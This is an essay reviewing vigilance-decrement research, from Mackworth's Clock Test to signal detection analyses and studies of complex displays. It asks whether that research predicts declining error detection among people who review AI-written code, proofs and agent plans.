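# Do findings on vigilance apply to people reviewing complex AI output?

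## Watching for rare signals and reviewing AI output

In psychology, vigilance is the ability to stay alert for occasional signals over a long, unbroken period, called a watch or vigil. Radar operators, factory inspectors and nurses who monitor vital signs all need it. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people detect fewer signals, or respond to them more slowly, as a watch goes on. They call this decline the vigilance decrement.

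AI systems now produce large quantities of computer code, mathematical proofs and plans of action, and people have to find the errors. This work also involves long stretches of looking for something that is usually absent, and several writers have concluded that reviewers of AI output will suffer the same decrement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) already recommends enforced breaks and rotation for people who oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little direction. But the research on vigilance began with people who watched for small physical events, and finding a wrong assumption in a proof is a very different task, so it is far from obvious that the result carries over.

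### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The radar observers were well trained and motivated, but they missed more of the blips on their screens the longer they were on watch. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on military crews, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

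Mackworth built a simpler display, the Clock Test. A hand moved round a dial in equal steps and occasionally took a double step. For two hours, the observer's only task was to report every double step. Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes, then more gradually for the rest of the session.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, report that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the loss. The telephone call helped even though it offered hardly any rest. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants watched a similar clock and also pressed buttons in response to flashes of light. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double steps and reacted more slowly to the flashes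 as the session went on. Both changes were much smaller in a group that stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes. The loss therefore seems to depend on time on task, meaning how long a person has worked without a real break, and that break may be quite short.

Many later experiments found the same decline with other displays. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. In especially demanding tasks it can begin within the first few minutes. Mackworth's observers kept declining slowly after the first half hour, so these figures describe most of the loss but not necessarily all of it.

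### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to report

A count of missed signals doesn't show why they were missed. The observer may fail to tell the signal from the ordinary events around it, or may notice something and decide that it is not enough to report. Researchers use several measures to separate these two causes.

Suppose an observer watches a display for 20 minutes and must inspect 30 events a minute. This event rate includes both signals and non-signals. Of the 600 events, 20 are signals. The observer reports 15 of them, a hit rate of 75 percent, and wrongly reports 29 of the 580 non-signals, a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

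Sensitivity, with the symbol d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the observer tells signals from non-signals, whatever the observer's readiness to report. The usual formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Here d′ is 0.67 − (−1.64), or about 2.3. The criterion is the amount of evidence that the observer wants before reporting a signal.

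Suppose that an hour later the same observer reports only 12 of 20 signals. If false alarms have also dropped, from 29 to 11, d′ is still about 2.3. The observer can tell signals from non-signals as well as before but has become more cautious about reporting signals. If false alarms have stayed at 29, d′ has fallen to about 1.9, and the observer has become worse at telling them apart. Psychologists still dispute how much each change contributes to the vigilance decrement.

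Hits and false alarms are fairly easy to define for review. A hit is a real defect that the reviewer flags, and a false alarm is an objection to sound work. Event rate is harder to define because it is unclear whether an event in a code review is a line, a function, or the whole change. The rate would be useful to know because people detect fewer signals when events come faster, and their detection tends to decline more steeply over time.

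### An hour with code, a proof and a plan

A programmer reviews a change that a coding agent has made to a dozen files. The automated tests pass. The programmer reads the description, picks a file to start with, follows one function into code the agent didn't change, runs something to check a suspicion, and returns to the change. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis observes that someone who writes code by hand cannot get far without understanding it, whereas a reviewer can accept a change while mistakenly believing they have understood it.

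The programmer most needs to find conceptual errors, which a person can see only by understanding the work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives two examples from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The proper method is to average the speeds of each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the final figures fell within the accepted range, and the team found the error only by reviewing the procedure. In the other task, agents label moments of leg movement in a video. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one. If an agent overlooks this when moving data between the two, every label can shift by one frame, while the code runs without errors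 and the plot still looks plausible.

A mathematician checking an AI-written proof may spend most of an hour on a few lines. A typical fault is a step used where a condition it requires fails. For example, the proof might exchange a limit and an integral without having established that this is allowed. The line looks like correct lines in textbooks, and to see the gap on page nine, the mathematician has to remember what the proof assumed about its functions on page two. If a proof checker such as Lean has already verified the steps, the human reader still has to check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

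Reviewing a plan is slightly different because the work has not happened yet. For example, an agent might propose to move a company's customer records to a new database in twelve steps, which an engineer has to approve. Each step may be sensible while the whole plan rests on the false assumption that nobody will edit the records during the move. According to Mitchell and colleagues, good approval requires the engineer to judge each decision point as an expert, foresee unintended results, and keep in mind the agent's goal, present state and earlier actions. Reviewing the code later cannot replace this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, points out that commands an agent runs, or passwords it reads, may never show up in a code change.

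Reviewers do not check all AI output with the same care. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who oversee AI agents, participants adjusted how carefully they checked based on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One participant described checking a few functions and moving on without reading the rest.

The table compares Mackworth's clock with the review of finished AI output.

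| | Watching the clock | Reviewing AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Type of error | A physical change: one step twice as long as the others | A conceptual error, such as a wrong assumption or an unhandled case |
| Pace | The clock sets it | Largely self-paced, though deadlines and queues press |
| Does the error stay visible? | No, it is over in a moment | Yes, and the reviewer can look back |
| Memory load | Low: the length of a normal step | High: the requirements, earlier steps and the rest of the system |
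| Interest | Low | Varies from an absorbing proof to pages of reformatted code |
| Expertise | A short explanation is enough | Often years of training |

The right-hand column fits less well when a person supervises an agent while it runs. Passi and Singh point out that plans and context keep changing during the run, and the supervisor has to keep up. The pace of this work, at least, is closer to that of the clock test.

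Differences like those in the table have also worried researchers in neighbouring fields. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020), a review of why people fall for online deception, cautions that many laboratory vigilance tasks are boring and have a light workload, and that experiments are needed to determine whether their results extend to busy offices.

### From the clock to the reviewer

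Recent writers on AI oversight have often been less cautious. In *Waved Through*, a 2026 essay on checking machine output, Voss describes the Clock Test and puts the fall in detection at 10 to 15 percent within half an hour. Voss later treats the limits of human code review as the same limit that Mackworth measured, and pictures the human capacity for checking as a curve that has stayed flat since 1948 while the volume of AI-written changes climbs.

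Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, also cite Mackworth and write that reflexive approval of agents' code "mirrors" the vigilance decrement. But their evidence comes from reviews spread over 207 days. A rise in approvals over months may be habituation, a tendency to approve that grows over many reviews and that a short rest does not remove. It is weak evidence about how reviewing changes between the first and last half hour of one afternoon.

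Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, argued in 2026 that human approval of agents' actions fails because people stop paying attention. *Smaller Batches Sharper Eyes*, by the blogger ppb1701, retells his example of a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false ones, no longer does. The blogger then applies the idea to a programmer who reads the first files of a large change carefully but by the twentieth is only matching patterns, again moving from a decline over weeks to one over minutes. The behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth is more guarded, writing in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that vigilance crumbles over long periods of monitoring and that findings of this kind "may translate fairly well to generative AI".

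The vigilance decrement is a decline within a session, so it can support only claims about what happens within a session. This limit matters because problems on different time scales need different remedies. A break should help reviewers who get worse during a session, but it will not undo a habit of approving that has grown over weeks. Reviewers would miss other errors even in their first five minutes, because the fault looks too much like correct work or because they don't know enough to see it, and changing the schedule will not help with those.

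That argument is rarely spelled out. It needs four premises:

1. People detect fewer signals the longer they have been on a watch.
2. The perceptual nature of the signals is not what causes this fall.
3. Reviewing AI output shares the conditions that do matter for it.
4. The reviewer's engagement, expertise and control over the pace do not cancel the effect.

If all four hold, reviewers should detect fewer conceptual errors the longer they review without a real break.

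Premise 1 is the laboratory finding, and Premise 2 is needed to apply it outside the laboratory. If people's performance declined only because brief or faint changes strain the senses, we could not infer anything from the finding about someone reading a proof.

Premise 3 depends on which conditions are relevant. Length and lack of interruption are obvious candidates. Another is low prevalence, meaning that few of the inspected items contain an error. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, describes people who must spend effort reviewing outputs that are almost always correct, a situation that becomes more common as AI systems improve. Scarce feedback might be another shared condition, since a reviewer who misses a defect may not hear of it for months, if ever.

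Premise 4 concerns the rows of the table where the two kinds of work differ most. Someone could accept everything before it and still expect a mathematician who is absorbed in a proof, and can reread any line, to do as well in the second hour as in the first.

Even a sound version of the argument would establish only the direction of the change. The four premises don't imply that reviewers lose 10 percent or that the loss comes within half an hour; those figures come from the clock task. A false premise wouldn't show that reviewers stay sharp either, because they might tire for reasons unrelated to vigilance, and only measurements of people doing review could reveal that.

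## What declines during a watch

Premise 1, that people detect fewer signals the longer they have been on a watch, is well supported. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley write in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that hundreds of laboratory studies have reproduced it. Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether people who detect fewer signals have become worse at seeing them, but writers who apply the finding to AI reviewers tend to assume that they have. The disagreement matters because a reviewer who can no longer see an error needs different support from one who sees it and lets it pass.

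### Three ways to miss a signal

In signal detection theory, each event gives the observer some amount of evidence for a signal. The amount varies, even between events of the same kind, so signals and non-signals produce two bell curves that overlap. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and the criterion is the position of the cutoff. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, d′ is z(H) − z(F), as before, and researchers estimate the criterion as

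c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

When c is zero, the cutoff lies midway between the curves and the observer leans towards neither answer. A positive c means the observer leans towards "no signal".

Suppose an observer begins a watch with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645, d′ is 2.49 and c is 0.40. An hour later the hit rate has fallen to 65 percent. The table gives three possible explanations and the false alarm rate expected under each.

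| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| An hour later: stricter criterion | 65% | 2% | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| An hour later: lower sensitivity | 65% | 5% | 2.03 | 0.63 |
| An hour later: not attending to 19% of events | 65% | 4% | 2.13 | 0.68 |

As in the earlier example, when hits fall, d′ hardly changes if false alarms fall too, but drops if false alarms stay the same. When sensitivity falls, c also rises, even if the observer demands as much evidence as before. This is because c is measured from the midpoint between the signal and non-signal curves, which shifts as the signal curve moves towards the non-signal curve. A higher c therefore does not by itself show that someone has become more cautious.

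The last row covers an observer who sometimes isn't attending at all. Klein and Feltmate trace this explanation to Jerison and Pickett, who in 1963 pointed to the observer's decisions about whether to look at the display. Someone who is looking away or daydreaming reports nothing, so produces neither hits nor false alarms. In the table, this observer attends to 81 percent of events and performs as well as ever on those. The formulas still give a lower d′ and a higher c, so the result looks like a mixture of the other two explanations.

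### Broadbent and Gregory against Mackworth and Taylor

The British psychologist Donald Broadbent was among the first to apply signal detection theory to watches. At a symposium in 1961, he said he strongly suspected that the criterion, not d′, changed during a watch and recovered after a rest. Two years later, he and Margaret Gregory published evidence from experiments with sounds and lights, in which observers' criteria became stricter with time on task. But Klein and Feltmate point out that the hit rate in that study did not fall, so the observers did not show the decline that the change in criterion was meant to explain.

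In the same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported the opposite. Their observers watched a steadily moving clock hand for occasional brief pauses, and d′ fell as the watch went on. It fell even when observers had to choose between alternatives, a procedure in which readiness to report makes no difference.

Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and some flashes were slightly brighter than others. After every flash, participants answered yes or no and said whether they were sure. d′ again held steady. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity falls only when a task requires difficult adjustments of the senses. Klein and Feltmate find this very unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor had seen d′ fall in both easy and hard versions of their task, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

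The speed of the task was a better candidate for explaining the loss of sensitivity. Jane Mackworth later used brighter flashes as signals and found that d′ fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly, but not when they came slowly. She also compared a steadily moving clock with the jumping clock that Norman Mackworth had used in the 1940s, and found a loss of sensitivity only with the steady one. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that Norman Mackworth's result, the most famous in the field, may have been largely a change of criterion.

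Low prevalence seems to shift the criterion in the same direction. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed observers a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. Depending on the condition, between 2 and 36 percent of rows contained a larger disk. Averaged over the conditions, d′ did not change with time on task. The criterion became a little stricter, and more so where larger disks were rare.

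In 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 newer studies that applied it to watches, roughly half of them in industry. He concluded that a loss of sensitivity "cannot be taken for granted". A stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the fall in hits, and frequently all of it. When d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20 percent, close to the drop from 2.49 to 2.03 in the example above.

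In 1971, Broadbent concluded that when signals are brief, d′ should fall if the event rate is high, but only the criterion should become stricter if the rate is low. He expected no decline in detections when signals stay in view. A wrong assumption in a proof stays in view for as long as the mathematician cares to look. Broadbent was generalising from the experiments of his day, none of which involved proofs, but his exception is a reason not to assume that premise 1 applies to every kind of looking.

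### Memory load and event rate

Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies sorted the published experiments to try to establish when sensitivity falls. They considered whether observers watched or listened, how many sources they monitored, how fast events came, and whether they had to compare each event with a standard held in memory. Tasks that require this comparison are called successive. In a simultaneous task, everything the observer needs for the judgement is present at once, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other. *Vigilance*, Judi See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories, classes Norman Mackworth's clock task as successive because observers had to remember the length of a normal step.

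Parasuraman found that sensitivity had fallen only in successive tasks with a high event rate, at least one event about every 2.5 seconds, and it did not always fall in those. Whether people watched or listened made no apparent difference.

Parasuraman tested the rule in 1979 with two experiments. In the first, participants listened for 45 minutes to sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. Those with the simultaneous task heard bursts of noise and reported any that contained a tone. Those with the successive task heard the tone every time and reported when it was slightly louder. Participants rated their confidence after each sound, which gave a better estimate of sensitivity than a plain yes or no. Hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, as expected if everyone's criterion had become stricter. Only the group with the successive task and the fast sounds also lost sensitivity.

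The second experiment used pairs of lights. When both lights dimmed together, participants had to remember the normal brightness, and their d′ fell over the session. When only one light dimmed, or a small circle appeared inside one light, hits fell but d′ did not.

Memory may not have been the reason for this result. Comparing something with a remembered item usually takes longer than comparing two things in view, and most vigilance tasks impose a deadline on each response. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) separated the effect of memory from that of the deadline. Participants watched pairs of letters for 40 minutes, with a new pair every two seconds. One group reported pairs that differed in letter or colour, and the other reported a red "p" with a blue "d", a combination they had to remember. The researchers first adjusted the display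 time for each participant, to about half a second on average, so that everyone started at a similar level. The memory group declined more than the other group when the analysis imposed a response deadline, but the two declined by similar amounts when it did not.

If the same is true of other successive tasks, part of the performance loss attributed to memory demands comes from time pressure. That would be good news for reviewers, who have to remember a great deal but are seldom limited to two seconds per line.

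### The 1995 meta-analysis

See, Howe, Warm and Dember tested Parasuraman's rule on a larger body of work in 1995. They gathered 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, with 138 experimental conditions, and calculated how much sensitivity had fallen in each. They also added a distinction that matters for AI review, between sensory tasks, where the signal is a physical change, and symbolic tasks, which use digits, letters or words. These are the results as Klein and Feltmate reprint them:

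| Task | Event rate | Stimulus | Conditions | Effect size (fall in sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Low | Sensory | 7 | 0.91 |
| Simultaneous | Low | Symbolic | 1 | 0.00 |
| Simultaneous | High | Sensory | 30 | 0.74 |
| Simultaneous | High | Symbolic | 30 | 0.47 |
| Successive | Low | Sensory | 15 | 0.38 |
| Successive | Low | Symbolic | 3 | 0.78 |
| Successive | High | Sensory | 45 | 0.72 |
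| Successive | High | Symbolic | 5 | 0.76 |
| All | | | 138 | 0.71 |

Parasuraman's rule fits these results poorly. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, and the largest average effect was in slow, simultaneous, sensory tasks, where he would have predicted none. See and her colleagues concluded that observers lose some of their ability to tell signals from non-signals in many kinds of task. The effect of event rate depended on the type of task. From the slowest rates to the fastest, the predicted effect rose from near zero to about 1.0 in successive sensory tasks and to about 0.5 in simultaneous symbolic tasks. In simultaneous sensory and successive symbolic tasks, it declined modestly as events came faster.

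The symbolic rows of this table are the most relevant to reviewers, but they contain only 39 conditions, and 30 of those are from fast simultaneous tasks. The other three rows have one, three and five conditions. Reviewing code is arguably closest to a slow successive task with symbols, because the reviewer reads at a moderate pace and compares each part with requirements found elsewhere. That row has an effect size of 0.78, which is above the overall average but is based on only three conditions. The label "symbolic" also covers very simple tasks. In one that Klein and Feltmate give as an example, every item was a blurry digit and the signal was a zero.

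See and her colleagues calculated the effect sizes by dividing the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by the square root of the mean square error for the effect of time, a measure of the random variation in that comparison. The result depends on how consistent people were as well as on how much sensitivity they lost. An effect size of 0.71 therefore does not mean that observers missed 71 percent of signals, or 71 percent more of them. Suppose the observer from the first example starts with 80 percent hits and keeps the false alarm rate at 5 percent. An effect size of 0.71 then means a fall to 74 percent hits if the random variation is 0.3 units of d′, or to 66 percent if it is 0.6 units.

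The eight rows sum to 136 conditions, not the reported 138, and their average, weighted by the number of conditions, is about 0.64, not 0.71. Two missing conditions could hardly explain the lower average, because each would need an effect size of about 5.5. The overall figure may come from a different weighting, or one of the entries may be wrong. The 0.71 figure is worth checking against the 1995 paper before citing it.

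### The trouble with rare false alarms

A more serious objection concerns the sensitivity scores that went into the analysis. In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that most modern vigilance tasks cannot distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion, because observers make almost no false alarms. As Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*, a stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, but a false alarm rate near zero has no room to fall. Only the hits go down, which lowers the calculated d′ even if sensitivity has not changed.

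An observer who catches 80 percent of signals and makes one false alarm in 580 non-signals has a d′ of 3.77. If the observer becomes more cautious, with no loss of sensitivity, and hits fall to 65 percent, the false alarm rate should drop to about one in 2,800. But the next block has only 580 non-signals, so the most likely count is zero. Because z(0) is infinite, researchers have to substitute a small number. If they enter half a false alarm, d′ comes out at 3.52, an apparent drop of 0.25 even though sensitivity has not changed.

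Thomson and his colleagues backed the argument with an experiment in which people watched a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in the names of other animals, which drew more false alarms than the usual names of household objects. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they counted every response. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals, the criterion had become stricter and sensitivity had not changed.

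Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* that researchers calculate the criterion from the same two rates as d′, so a shortage of false alarms distorts both and cannot count against sensitivity alone. This is a fair point, but it still leaves the older results uncertain. They also cited a 1997 experiment in which varying the strength of the signals changed performance as a change in sensitivity should. That seems less relevant, because nobody doubted that faint signals are harder to tell from non-signals, and the dispute was about whether people get worse at telling them apart over time.

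The five critics later gave the disputed task to 130 people in a laboratory and reproduced the 2016 result when they used nonparametric and corrected measures of signal detection (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2019, *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*).

Even those measures can mislead. A′, a popular nonparametric substitute for d′, is supposed to require fewer assumptions about the curves. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, even though true sensitivity stayed the same. Their laboratory had earlier reported a small fall in A′, from 0.905 to 0.886, in a test that mixes several attention tasks. Other researchers reanalysed a large data set from the same kind of test with a method that allows for lapses of attention. The evidence then pointed to lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity.

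That method varies the strength of the signal. Gyles and colleagues explain that two numbers, the hit rate and the false alarm rate, cannot determine four unknowns: sensitivity, the criterion, how often attention lapses, and how often a person guesses "yes" during a lapse. If researchers present signals of many strengths and plot how often people report each one, they get a more informative, S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top end because an inattentive person misses even obvious signals. Guessing affects the bottom end.

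*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* applied this method to 356 participants, who reported when the gap between two small shapes exceeded a set size. The shapes appeared 40 times a minute in moving visual noise, under conditions meant to encourage a loss of sensitivity. The analysis gave decisive evidence that participants used a stricter criterion, lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less often as the watch went on. It also gave decisive evidence against a fall in sensitivity. An earlier study had found such a fall, but a reanalysis traced it to a badly specified model.

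Two recent experiments from one laboratory produced different results on whether sensitivity (d′) declines during a watch. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025), 56 people watched a stream of images and pressed a key when one stayed on screen for 1,200 milliseconds instead of 800. Over time, d′ fell and the criterion became stricter. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), the images lasted 1,640 or 2,040 milliseconds, and participants had to judge each one as short or long. The criterion again became stricter, but there was no detectable change in d′. Participants also left more images unanswered as time went on, but this did not account for the change in criterion.

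Either of two changes in the later experiment might have protected sensitivity. Answers were compulsory, which let researchers tell a considered "no" from silence, and the event rate was roughly 36 images a minute instead of 71. Parasuraman's rule allows for a loss of sensitivity in both experiments, because both tasks required people to remember a standard duration and both were fast by his definition.

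Results from the newer methods suggest that the decline usually comes from a stricter criterion and lapses of attention. But these methods have covered only a few kinds of task, and Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out losses of sensitivity in all tasks. They recommend repeating the 1995 classification with measures that avoid these artefacts. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, researchers still rely too heavily on hit rates and reaction times.

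Premise 1 still holds because it is a claim about hits, but it supports a narrower conclusion than many people draw from it. If the argument about AI review is sound, reviewers will report fewer errors as a session goes on, but they may be just as able to recognise an error as when they started.

### What each decline would look like in a reviewer

A programmer whose criterion has become stricter still notices an odd default value late in the session but no longer thinks it worth a comment. The programmer then raises fewer unfounded objections as well as catching fewer errors, and can seem to have improved to a manager who judges reviewers by the quality of their comments. Suppose one change in ten contains an error. With the figures from the first table, 64 percent of the programmer's objections are correct at the start of the session. After the criterion has tightened, 78 percent are correct,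 but the programmer misses 35 percent of the errors instead of 20 percent.

If sensitivity has fallen instead, the share of correct objections drops to 59 percent, because the reviewer raises as many unfounded doubts as before but overlooks more real faults. By contrast, a reviewer whose attention lapses would leave several pages without comments and miss obvious errors on them, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist.

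These patterns are clearest if the evidence for an error comes in degrees, as the brightness of a flash does. Gyles and colleagues doubt that this is true of many symbolic tasks. Someone judging whether one digit in a pair is odd and the other even will rarely be misled by weak evidence. Most mistakes are probably slips or guesses, so a drop in d′ may be spurious. Some errors in AI output are similar. For example, a reviewer checking whether an index starts at zero or one will usually know the answer. Other errors, such as a doubtful modelling assumption, can more easily be suspected to varying degrees. Asking reviewers how confident they are in each judgement would help distinguish the two kinds of error.

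The remedies differ because encouraging a reviewer to speak up produces more false alarms if the reviewer has lost sensitivity than if the reviewer has adopted a stricter criterion. The reviewer with the stricter criterion can return to catching 80 percent of errors while objecting to about 5.5 percent of sound changes, close to the original rate. The reviewer who has lost sensitivity would have to object to 12 percent of sound changes to catch as many errors.

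One way to loosen a criterion is to change the rewards. In an example from See, an observer gains nine points for each signal caught, loses nine for each miss, and gains or loses only one point on each non-signal. If one item in ten contains an error, the best criterion under this payoff is neutral. If one in a hundred does, the best criterion (c) for an observer with a d′ of 2.49 is about 0.96, which gives a hit rate of only 61 percent. Some tightening is therefore a sensible response to rare errors, but it becomes a problem when the organisation cares more about misses than the reviewer's incentives reflect. Experiments on payoffs have had mixed results. In a 1997 study by See and her colleagues, more lenient payoffs raised both hits and false alarms. In an earlier study by Williges, where observers already knew how common the signals were, payoffs affected false alarms but not hits.

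Another approach is to plant errors so that they are less rare. In an experiment by Mackie, Wylie and Smith, which See describes, sonar operators stood simulated four-hour watches on four consecutive nights. Performance declined in a control group but not among operators who received four artificial signals an hour. Planted errors could also prevent a decline among reviewers, provided that they look like real ones. In a later study, Donald inserted artificial incidents into 90 minutes of surveillance video, and the benefits were not statistically significant, possibly because staged behaviour is hard to make convincing.

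None of this would do much for a reviewer who has lost sensitivity, who needs errors to stand out more or the comparison to be easier. See suggests giving sentries photographs of real and false intrusions, so they can compare what they see with a picture rather than a memory. Reviewers could similarly be shown the requirement beside the code that is supposed to meet it, or a theorem's conditions beside the step that uses it.

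A rest could help with any of the three. Broadbent believed that even the recovery after a pause was a change of criterion, so if reviewers do better after a break, that alone doesn't show what had declined. Criteria can also drift over weeks, which may be part of habituation, but the watches in the experiments lasted minutes or hours, so the results can't show whether the same process is involved.

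A second reviewer also helps, whatever the cause. If two people each catch 65 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 88 percent, while false alarms rise from 5 to almost 10 percent. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice. According to See, Wiener's 1964 tests found that two people detected more signals than one, but teams working side by side detected fewer than independent observers would have. Three people in separate booths did better than three who watched together, which is a reason to keep the second reviewer from reading the first one's comments.

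## Complex displays and symbolic signals

Premise 2 is that the perceptual nature of the signals does not cause the fall in detections. Mackworth's clock cannot test this, because his observers watched only for a movement. Other researchers made the task more like reading. Some filled the display with aircraft or symbols and made each signal easy to see and slow to disappear. Others kept the display simple but used signals that depend on the value of a digit or the meaning of a word. If detections also fall in these tasks, premise 2 becomes more credible.

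### Radar displays with many aircraft

Elliott objected in 1960 that close simulations of radar and sonar search had never produced the rapid decline seen in the laboratory (recounted in Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, 1977). Operators sometimes got slowly worse over a two-hour watch, but more often they did not.

*Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) describes nine experiments that Adams's group at the University of Illinois ran for the US Air Force to find out whether people's performance declines on complex displays. In several of them, aircraft symbols moved slowly across a screen for three hours. Each symbol normally showed the letter G, and the signal was a change to F that lasted 20 seconds. In the first experiment, people detected at least 96 percent of signals in every condition, so Adams looked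 at how quickly they responded.

In that experiment, 24 people each watched six aircraft. Half of them only reported which aircraft had changed. The other half also decided whether that aircraft was above or below a line across the screen and whether its number was odd or even. The first group became slower during the session, but the second did not. Another experiment, with four groups of 15 and either 6 or 36 aircraft, gave the same result. People watching 36 aircraft responded more slowly from the start, but they slowed no more over time than people watching six. Across the nine experiments, the slowing was usually less than a second and never more than two seconds.

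Adams concluded that findings from simple watches did not seem to apply to complex ones, and that operators whose work involved decisions were unlikely to decline at all. Reviewers make decisions constantly, but the decisions in these experiments were trivial, and people made one only after finding a signal, at most about once a minute. Between signals, people who had to make decisions were doing the same watching as people who didn't. Adams also tried a harder mental task, in which people had to remember the last number shown at each of four places. They slowed down about as much as people who only pressed a button.

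In Adams's first experiment, people also took longer to notice a change in an aircraft that was far from the others, and this delay grew as the session went on. They seem to have concentrated on the cluster and neglected the outlier. A signal that stays in view for 20 seconds is little help to someone who is looking elsewhere. This finding may matter more for review, because a reviewer might similarly neglect a small configuration file at the edge of a large change.

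He also tested whether the losses build up from day to day. Twelve people watched for three hours on nine consecutive days and once more after a week's rest. They slowed down within sessions but were no slower on later days. Twelve others, who watched a crowded display, became faster from day to day until about the seventh day. The within-session decline can therefore recur without lasting deterioration, at least over ten sessions. These people had no AI system to trust or distrust, so the result is little evidence of whether reviewers' habits of approval change over months.

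Thackray and colleagues describe a 1966 study in which Howell, Johnston and Goldstein found a much larger effect. People watched a grid of letters and digits for 100 minutes and pressed a button whenever a symbol appeared or disappeared. Response times rose in every condition. In the hardest one, with 32 symbols and only 36 changes an hour, the average rose from 8 to 22 seconds. The fastest responses did not slow, but the slowest went from 24 to 46 seconds. When changes came 90 times an hour, having more symbols on the grid did not make the slowdown worse.

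Thackray and colleagues ran their own experiment to test whether the number of aircraft matters. They divided 48 male students into three groups of 16, who watched a simulated air traffic control display with 4, 8 or 16 aircraft for two hours. A label beside each aircraft gave its identity, altitude and speed. The signal was an altitude reading of 999, which appeared ten times in each half hour and stayed on the screen for up to a minute.

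With 4 or 8 aircraft, the students took about 2.5 and 3.7 seconds on average to respond, and these times did not reliably change during the session. With 16 aircraft, they took 7.6 seconds on average and became slower as the session went on. Each student's longest response time in a half hour rose from an average of 17 seconds at the start to 23 at the end, while the shortest times hardly changed. The students missed only one of the 1,920 signals in the whole experiment.

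A few very long delays among otherwise normal responses suggest occasional lapses of attention, not a general slowing. Some students partly closed their eyes, more often later in the session, but these closures averaged only 2.4 seconds and cannot explain delays of 20 seconds. Thackray and colleagues thought people may stop looking attentively when most looks reveal nothing. This would also explain why Howell's participants did better when changes were more frequent. But it does not explain why 36 aircraft produced no extra slowing in Adams's experiment, and Thackray and colleagues had no ready explanation for this. Practice might account for the difference, since Adams's participants had a practice session on an earlier day and Thackray's had only three minutes of practice. With 15 or 16 people in a group, the difference could also be due to chance.

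These experiments support part of premise 2. People slowed down in some conditions even though the signals were neither faint nor brief. The slowing rarely led to misses, which fits Broadbent's expectation that people would detect just as many signals if the signals stayed in view. For a reviewer, though, a delay becomes a miss if the review ends first. Thackray's students had to watch for the full two hours, but a programmer can approve a change after ten minutes and miss an error that would have taken eleven to notice.

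### When a flat line is bad news

More complicated monitoring tasks can also produce a faster decline in performance. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which Harry Jerison asked observers to monitor three clocks at once. Their performance began to fall with the first signal, instead of after five or ten minutes.

Adams, however, lists a 1957 study by Jerison and Wallis among several experiments with complex tasks that found no decline. The two accounts may be compatible. If people lose most of their accuracy in the first few minutes, it will look low but steady when one half hour is compared with the next. In a thesis by Darr, 68 students did a monitoring task and an inspection task on a computer, and the results suggested that complexity lowers the hit rate but also reduces its decline over time. Someone who finds that reviewers do no worse in their second hour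 should therefore also check how many errors they caught in the first.

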